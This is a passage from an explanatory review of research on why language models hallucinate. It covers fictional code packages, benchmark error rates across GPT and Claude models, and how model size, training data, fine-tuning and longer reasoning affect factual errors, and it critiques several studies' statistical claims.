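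Wording also mattered. The models invented code for 94% of the fictional npm packages but for only 14% of misspelled real package names. Requests phrased as routine work for internal documentation led to hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests that began "I'm learning" and named the language. Wording may also explain why Fan and colleagues found models more cautious about fictitious artworks. Their questions asked for a fact about the artwork, whereas a request to use a package implies that the package exists.

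Most developers don't ask for fictional packages by name, so it also matters how often models introduce them unprompted. Krishna and colleagues gave 11 models a range of coding tasks in JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which mentioned no fictional package, and counted the replies that used at least one nonexistent package. The rate, averaged over the three languages, was about 11% for the four models with 70 billion parameters or more and 27% for the seven smaller ones. Krishna and colleagues found the effect of size statistically significant (p = 0.00028), although they used an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

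Models built from the same base complicate this result:

| Model | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.4% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24.4% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| Nemotron, built on Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The smaller Llama model hallucinated less than the larger one in two of the three languages. Nemotron, NVIDIA's version of the larger Llama model, has the same number of parameters but different post-training. Its hallucination rate in JavaScript was 0.2%, compared with 24.4% for the larger Llama model. The study doesn't isolate which part of NVIDIA's training made the difference.

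### Long answers with sources

On HalluHard, models write longer replies with cited sources, and Fan and colleagues ran each conversation for three turns. To limit costs, they used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per field. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and marked each reply as a whole. The table gives hallucination rates for models from two families, all released in 2025 and tested here without web search.

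| Field | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medicine | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

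Fan and colleagues conclude that more capable models hallucinate less, and the averages support this. The gains are large in law and programming but small in research and medicine. In medicine, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts, so these comparisons show the effect of using a more capable model from the same company, which may differ in more than size. Newer versions also hallucinated less. GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8%, 13 points lower than GPT-5, whereas GPT-5 was only four points lower than GPT-5 mini.

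These rates are high partly because the marking is strict. A claim fails if the cited source supports only part of it, so a true statement with an imperfect citation counts as a hallucination. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims, but 83.9% failed the check on content. Paper titles appear all over the web, while the details are often only in the full text, so a model can learn that a paper exists without learning its findings.

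In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. In programming it fell, because conversations usually narrowed from a broad project to a single function. Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. For research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared later, depending on the model.

Turning on reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. Raising the reasoning effort did not consistently lower it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels.

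Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason harder write longer, more detailed replies, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes. The number of different references in Opus's legal answers rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort. A longer answer leaves the reader with more false claims to find even if the error rate per claim stays constant. That rate rises only if the added claims are more often false than the rest, for instance because they are more detailed.

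Web search made a bigger difference than the choice of model within a family. It cut Opus's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, while moving from Haiku to Opus lowered the rate by less than 20 points. Search also lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. On research questions, that model's faulty references fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. In programming, however, Opus's rate rose slightly with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

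### Claims that larger models are less reliable

The idea that larger models are less truthful goes back at least to 2021, when larger models scored lower on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular myths. Post-training can teach a model to reject a well-known myth, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that larger models had become more capable yet gave confident wrong answers, according to the summary in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026). This can happen if a larger model attempts questions that a smaller one would have declined.

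That pattern is not a general rule for newer models. Dasu and colleagues also gave their 17 models 91 ordinary, solvable coding tasks. Models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated on about 11% of these on average, and the other two size groups on about 3%. The models wrongly refused in only one of the 1,547 replies. MiniMax-M3, the best model on impossible requests, reached its output limit on 8 of the 91 tasks without producing an answer.

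Chakrabarti's own paper makes a newer case that reliability falls with size. It examines how the error rate changes within a long answer, using models from three families with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Claude, with web search for two of the three tests, marks each claim as supported or unsupported. The "knowledge gap" is the hallucination rate at the start of the answer, and "knowledge degradation" is the relative rise by the end:

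degradation = (rate at end − rate at start) / rate at start

The paper's two headline figures come from testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models on writing biographies. The knowledge gap fell sevenfold, from 97.0% for the smallest model to 13.8% for the largest. Degradation grew 39-fold, from 5.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 229.6% in the one with 32 billion.

The second figure is misleading because the starting rate limits how much the rate can rise. If 97% of a model's opening claims are false, the rate can rise by at most three percentage points, a relative rise of about 3%. A model that starts at 13.8% can have a relative rise of more than 600%. The appendix also reports the change on a log-odds scale, which has no such limit. On that scale, the effect of position in the answer doubled between the same two models, from 0.82 to 1.65.

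The error rate at the end of the answer is more useful to a reader. It can be estimated from the paper's results for LongFact++, a set of prompts on many subjects:

| Qwen3 model | Rate at start | Relative rise | Approximate rate at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
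| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

Each larger model was more accurate than the one before it at both the start and the end of the answer. The drop in accuracy from start to end, measured in percentage points, was largest at 4 billion parameters, so it does not grow steadily with model size.

The evidence that errors lead to further errors has a similar weakness. Within answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the larger model was less likely to err in both cases. The chance of an error fell from 80% to 50% after a false claim and from 74% to 29% after a true one. The ratio grew because the chance fell more after true claims.

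The paper's title therefore overstates its results, but accuracy does decline within answers. The decline was statistically significant in 20 of 22 combinations of model and test on biographies and LongFact++. On a third test, about subjects that people had raised with real chatbots, the largest Qwen3 model began with a hallucination rate of 45%, about half that of the smallest. By the end, the rates were roughly 85% for the largest and 92% for the smallest, so most of the advantage had gone. Someone who finds the first few claims of a long answer correct should not assume that the rest are as accurate.

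Chakrabarti also tried to show what causes the decline. The experiment runs a larger model, called the oracle, alongside the model that is writing. For each candidate token x, it compares the probability p_M(x) from the writing model with the probability p_O(x) from the oracle:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The average of δ over the writing model's choices, μ, measures how far the two models disagree overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement differs from one candidate token to another. The average of δ² is exactly μ² plus the variance. Where the oracle strongly favours a token that the writing model underrates, the experiment replaces the writing model's probabilities for the next few tokens with

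q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + ν·δ(x))

The λ term makes a token less likely the further its δ is from the average, which shrinks the variance. The ν term keeps the average at μ. With the best settings, this removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer across six models. For Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Answer length hardly changed, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%.

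This is good evidence that the choice of tokens affects later errors, and that not every false claim comes from a missing fact. However, Chakrabarti picked the best settings for each model after seeing the results, and some models had only about 20 test answers. The method also needs a larger model running alongside the smaller one, so Chakrabarti presents the reduction as an upper limit, not as a practical remedy. Although μ stays fixed, the larger model's probabilities determine which tokens become less likely. The experiment reduces a smaller model's errors by using a larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger models are less reliable.

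## What more training data changes

A larger model can hold more facts, but it still has to learn them from its training text. Adding text can repeat the same facts more often, cover more distinct facts, or bring in newer or cleaner text. A bigger training set usually does some of each, and each affects hallucination differently.

Repeating facts in the training data should reduce hallucination about them, up to a point. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying how models memorise, reviews earlier findings that too much repetition can harm a model's overall performance and that careful removal of duplicates often improves it. *Position* (2026) notes that models progressively forget text from early in training unless the training returns to it.

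Training on more distinct facts should help a model answer questions that its earlier data did not cover, but the new and old facts must share the model's limited capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total a model memorises levels off near that capacity, so a larger dataset leaves less for each item.

Newer text covers events that an older model could only guess about, and cleaner text contains fewer myths to copy. Cleaning does not help with rare facts, since the singleton bound holds even if every training sentence is true. It could even hurt, because a strict filter may discard the only page that states a fact. To find facts that models had rarely been trained on, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) searched the text that data filters had set aside.

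### Training on facts that never repeat

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph so that they could control exactly which facts the models saw. The database stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. The team turned each triplet into a short string and trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch.

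Each triplet was a distinct fact and appeared once per epoch, or full pass through the training data, so the number of epochs was the number of times a model saw each fact. The team trained models on about 6.5 million triplets for up to 200 epochs, 65 million for up to 20, and the full 558 million for one or two.

The team tested models by giving them a subject and a predicate and having them write the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair. The team also held out 19,311 triplets and split the data by subject, so that a person's age in the training set could not reveal a held-out birth date.

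On a fixed dataset, larger and longer-trained models generally hallucinated less about the facts they had seen. A model of a given size needed 20 or more epochs, or passes through the data, to get close to its lowest hallucination rate, while developers commonly train for only one or a few. Even on the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model got about 5% of its training facts wrong. That error rate required a model about ten times larger than recommended by the scaling rule Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, and so about ten times the compute. The remaining errors were probably not due to a lack of capacity, because this model had roughly 250 parameters for every triplet.

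With the same model size and number of epochs, models trained on 65 million triplets had a higher hallucination rate than models trained on 6.5 million, meaning they got a larger share of their training facts wrong.

A model trained on the larger dataset can still give users fewer wrong answers. No model had a hallucination rate below 50% on the held-out facts, because most of those facts, such as the track names on an album, cannot be worked out from others. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions spread evenly over the 65 million triplets. A model trained on a tenth of the triplets has seen the answers to about 100 of the questions. If it gets 5% of those and 50% of the rest wrong, it gives about 455 wrong answers. A model trained on all 65 million would give only 200, even if it got 20% of its training facts wrong.

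With longer training, the hallucination rate on held-out facts first fell and then rose again as the models overfitted. That is, they fitted the training facts at the expense of everything else.

Part of the 5% came from how the models picked their words. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At 1.0 the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut the rate from about 5% to 1.5%. However, many questions in the graph, such as who wrote a paper, have several right answers, and the models gave fewer of them at low temperature. Hron and colleagues point out that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

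### Why this fits the usual scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how prediction loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, falls as models and datasets grow. In this experiment, both the training loss and the hallucination rate rose as the dataset grew. This exception to the scaling laws therefore comes from the kind of data, not from a difference in how loss and hallucination respond to more of it.

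More ordinary text gives the model more examples of recurring patterns, so it predicts new text better. Hron and colleagues suspect that more data lowers the loss on ordinary text because facts and phrases repeat. The triplets, by contrast, are mostly arbitrary facts, like birthdays, so a model trained on ten times as many has roughly ten times as much to memorise.

A model's average loss can fall without its recall of rare facts improving, because those facts make up so little of the average. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on invented biographies. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared once, twice, four times and so on up to 256 times. The biographies that appeared 256 times account for half of the training text and those that appeared once for 0.2%, so a model could get every fact in the latter wrong with almost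 no effect on its average loss.

Lu and Zhang compared training in a 16-bit number format with training in a 4-bit one. The final losses differed by only about 0.5%, but the 4-bit models needed 32% more exposures to each fact to recall the same share of facts. When the biographies made up 7% of a body of web text, the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100. These models had about 40 million parameters, so the thresholds for commercial models are probably different.

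### Rare facts in real training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made the classic measurement on real text in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since only about 60% of a sample of the counted documents contained anything relevant to the question.

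Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of questions correctly with about 10 relevant documents and over 55% with about 10,000. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model mostly got those wrong even with the documents.

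Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents as well as people who had the background text. Extending the trend for BLOOM gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction mentions only 10¹⁵. They also expected little benefit from collecting more web text. Mostly the same facts were common or rare in all five training sets they examined, so combining sources would mainly add text about facts that were already common.

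These results are now old, and the extrapolation has held up less well than the link between frequency and accuracy. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing piece after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counts as able to recall the fact if it also correctly answers four plain questions about it, two of which reverse the direction (asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, instead of where Oasis played theirs).

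GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. A fact's rarity affected recall much more than storage. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results without reasoning for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
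| Stored facts recalled | 63.3% | 84.6% |

If this is right, many errors about rare facts do not come from missing knowledge, and repetition matters partly because it makes a stored fact easier to recall. One weakness in the evidence is that a passage of about 100 words may help a model guess the missing piece. Another is that developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as a source, so the results are weak evidence about a fact that appears on one obscure web page.

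In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The hallucination rate was over 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The rate counts missing authors as well as wrong ones. If a model names two of a paper's three authors plus a stranger, the rate is 50%, because one of the four names is wrong and another is missing. The prompt asked for names only, which left little room for "I don't know", so the rates probably overstate how often the same models would invent authors if allowed to decline.

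Citation counts are a reasonable proxy for how often a paper appears in training data, since the most cited papers also appeared more often in two open training sets. A weaker proxy can hide the effect of frequency. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it, but it counted concepts in the test data, which may not reflect how often they occur in training text.

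### Teaching new facts after pretraining

Developers can also add facts in post-training by fine-tuning a model on questions with correct answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that adding facts this way can make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew.

The researchers first sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S model could answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples in turn, and drew 17 answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

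The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training on unknown facts alone did more damage. Accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

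Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. At the best stopping point, replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" cut the error rate from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, while accuracy fell from 43% to about 36%.

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model and only short questions, and trained for much longer than most developers would. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and found the same pattern. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new ones. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The two papers share an author, so the replication is not fully independent.

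They disagree about the cause. The 2024 paper suggested that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had no basis for answering about either kind, so a habit of guessing should have done equal harm with both. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. Running out of space to store facts would not explain the gap either. The more likely cause is interference: the model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

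Names that were part word and part code caused intermediate losses, ordered by how closely the model's internal representation of them resembled that of real cities. This is evidence against the concern that the model might treat codes as a separate task, which would weaken the comparison.

The harm is also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one epoch and penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions while it learned the new facts. This reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the same method reduced that loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

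### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

If no realistic amount of data removes every error, a detector might catch the rest. Hron and colleagues found hallucinations harder to detect in their larger models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found detection easier in larger models, but the two studies did not measure the same thing.

| | Hron and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
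|---|---|---|
| Statements to judge | The model's own answers | Ready-made true and false answers |
| Model size | 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters | 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters |
| Detector | The model itself, retrained to spot its errors | Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity |
| Measure | Area under the precision-recall curve | Area under the ROC curve |
| In larger models | Detection gets harder | Detection gets easier |

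The measures explain part of the conflict. Precision, the share of a detector's warnings that are right, depends on how common hallucinations are. Take a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half of all answers are hallucinations, 94% of its warnings are right. If only 5% are hallucinations, 46% of its warnings are right. The larger models hallucinated less, so their detectors would have scored lower even if they were equally good at telling hallucinations from correct answers. Hron and colleagues mistakenly state that their measure does not depend on the hallucination rate, but they acknowledge that the imbalance between hallucinations and correct answers strongly affected their detectors. Users still get a larger share of false alarms, whatever the cause.

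The area under the ROC curve does not have this weakness. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly picked hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 25 models, Lee and colleagues found that the area rose from 0.86–0.91 for models under 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

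But someone else had written the false answers. A larger model knows more, so it should be better at telling someone else's mistakes from the truth. Its own mistakes are more likely to involve facts it doesn't know or can't recall, so it has less to check them against. A small trial by Lee and colleagues shows that a method that detects other people's mistakes may not detect the model's own. They found the direction in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal activity that best separated ready-made true and false answers, then applied it to answers the model had written itself. It scored 0.477, no better than chance. A detector trained on the model's own answers might do better, but the trial did not include one, and the 25-model comparison did not test whether such detectors improve with model size.

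## What longer reasoning at answer time changes

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1. The table gives the results on SimpleQA and PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, wrong | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
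| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less. It noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research. The PersonQA figures fit the observation that o3 makes more claims. If they are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 per 100 questions.

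OpenAI's next reasoning models had mixed results. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reported PersonQA error rates of 49% for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for gpt-oss-20b. It also reported 36% for o4-mini, down from 48% in April, with no change in accuracy. The drop may reflect an update to o4-mini, since according to OpenAI's system cards, figures for models already in use come from their latest versions.

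GPT-5 came out the same month. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main reasoning model got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 46% for o3, and that the two models had almost the same accuracy. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model improved far more on its predecessor, o4-mini, reducing wrong answers from 75% to 26%. According to OpenAI, it declined to answer 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini, but its accuracy was only two points lower.

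GPT-5 also did better than o3 on prompts typical of real conversations. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports a false-claim rate of 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 12.7% for o3. GPT-5 made nearly as many correct claims per reply (7.2 against 7.7), so its lower rate did not come from saying much less. GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, had a rate of 12.9%, about the same as o3.

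All these models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so researchers have to vary reasoning length within a single model to isolate its effect.

### Ways to make a model reason for longer

Many commercial models have an effort setting, usually low, medium or high. Others accept a thinking budget, which is a target for the number of reasoning tokens. When an open-weight model is about to end its reasoning, researchers can append the word "Wait" and let it continue. They can also have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer.

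More reasoning could plausibly reduce hallucination. Writing down related facts may help the model recall one it could not produce immediately. The model can also check a tentative answer against other things it knows, or decline to answer after switching between several candidates. But each extra claim in the reasoning may be false, and later steps may build on it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, lists this build-up of unchecked claims as one of five hypotheses about the causes, and notes that longer reasoning also gives more chances to correct a mistake.

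### Fourteen models answering from memory

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models without web access. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from Google's FACTS Parametric test and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The researchers instructed every model except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to say "I don't know" unless it was sure.

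For most models, accuracy barely changed. At high effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort and was no more accurate on any test. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but gained nothing more at high effort.

Error rates often rose with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, they went up by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% on SimpleQA and over 85% on the other two tests were answers to questions it had declined at low effort.

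A combined score can hide this change. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted, stayed at around 52% even with ten times as many reasoning tokens. For the F-score to hold steady while the error rate rises by 9 points, accuracy on all questions has to rise by about 3 points, so the extra reasoning added roughly one right answer for every three wrong ones.

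Two models hallucinated less when they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini's error rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, cut its error rate by over 12 points on SimpleQA and about 8 on the others, but still made more errors than comparable open models. Neither model became much better at finding the answer. Of the SimpleQA errors that disappeared, 93% became abstentions for Grok-3 mini and 89% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

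Google's Gemini 2.5 models did become more accurate, mainly because small budgets had cut their reasoning short. On SimpleQA, both versions gained over six points when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they did not improve further at 2,048. One FRAMES question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the new birth year, 1958, but then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

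On a question of pure recall, the same increase led to a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what bond was set for Jeffrey Epstein at a Florida jail in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, it ran out and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it wrote that CNN, the New York Times and court documents all put the bond at $2 million, and gave that figure as its answer. It had no access to any of these sources, and the reference answer is $3,000.

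### How a guess turns into a certainty

Zhao and colleagues found similar reasoning in gpt-oss-20b. One question was which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, the model went through several years, settled on 2012, noted that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then described, as if from memory, a CV that gave that year and a list on the society's website with Mylopoulos's name under 2005. It ended up "fairly sure" and answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

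Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's habit of looking for support for what they already believe. Each invented memory makes the guess look better supported, but it comes from the same model that made the guess.

Their measurements only partly support this. When gpt-oss-20b got a SimpleQA question wrong, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Zhao and colleagues describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The better evidence is that wrong answers recurred more often in longer reasoning, frequently alongside made-up details.

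### Some reasoning against none

An appendix by Zhao and colleagues compares some reasoning with none, or almost none, in models that allow both, whereas the results so far compare longer reasoning with shorter. The table shows how results on SimpleQA changed when they switched reasoning on at a low setting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 44% |
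| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 3% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 58% → 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 40% → 28% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 19% → 67% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 47% → 64% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 was the only model that answered more questions and still made fewer errors, which requires better recall. GPT-5 mini recalled somewhat more, but most of its improvement came from declining to answer more often. The Qwen models recalled no more than before and declined more often. On FRAMES, where the model has to combine facts, reasoning raised accuracy for all six models, and GPT-5 rose from 15% to 65%.

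A second appendix tests repeated sampling. Five models answered each question up to 15 times, and the most common reply counted as the final answer. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them, but the error rate fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the eliminated errors became abstentions (74% of them for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA and 97% for the smaller Qwen3 model). A likely reason is that a guessing model gives a different wrong answer each time, as the chatbot did with Kalai's birthday, while "I don't know" is always the same reply and so can be the most common one. Extra computation can therefore reduce hallucination when it reveals disagreement between separate attempts, which a single long chain of thought tends to hide.

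### Facts that reasoning can bring back

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through, where there is no obvious reason it should. They drew up to 100 answers to each question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 model, and checked whether any of them was right. With reasoning, every model got at least one right answer on more questions, and in some comparisons on nearly twice as many.

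Part of the benefit comes from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which results got steadily worse.

The rest of the improvement comes from the facts the model writes down while reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. To test whether such facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. Across the test questions, this helped more than meaningless text of the same length.

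The method is less accurate when the recalled facts are false. On the SimpleQA questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty could explain some of this gap, since hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose facts a web search confirmed would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

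Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating the facts a model has stored from those it has not. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently never stored. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20 points for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 11 points for the most-viewed.

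Models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved gpt-oss-20b's recall by just over one point on two trivia tests. The same cue made three models worse at mathematics. They also showed that further training can teach models to recall more by reasoning.

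These studies mostly measure whether a model can reach the right answer, not how often it gives a wrong one. The first measure in *Thinking to Recall* counts a model as successful even if it is right only once in 100 attempts, but a user who asks that model once will probably get a wrong answer.

### What reasoning cannot add

Zhao and colleagues prove that reasoning from memory cannot give a model information that its training did not provide. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, picked at random from m equally likely candidates, like the arbitrary facts in Kalai and colleagues' analysis. Training produces a model, p̂. Any procedure that uses only this model sends it a sequence of prompts, collects the replies in a transcript T and derives a final answer R̂ from them. Long chains of thought and majority votes both fit this description.

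The proof uses the mutual information I(A; X | c), which measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows the question c. It is zero if X gives no information about the answer and log m if X determines the answer.

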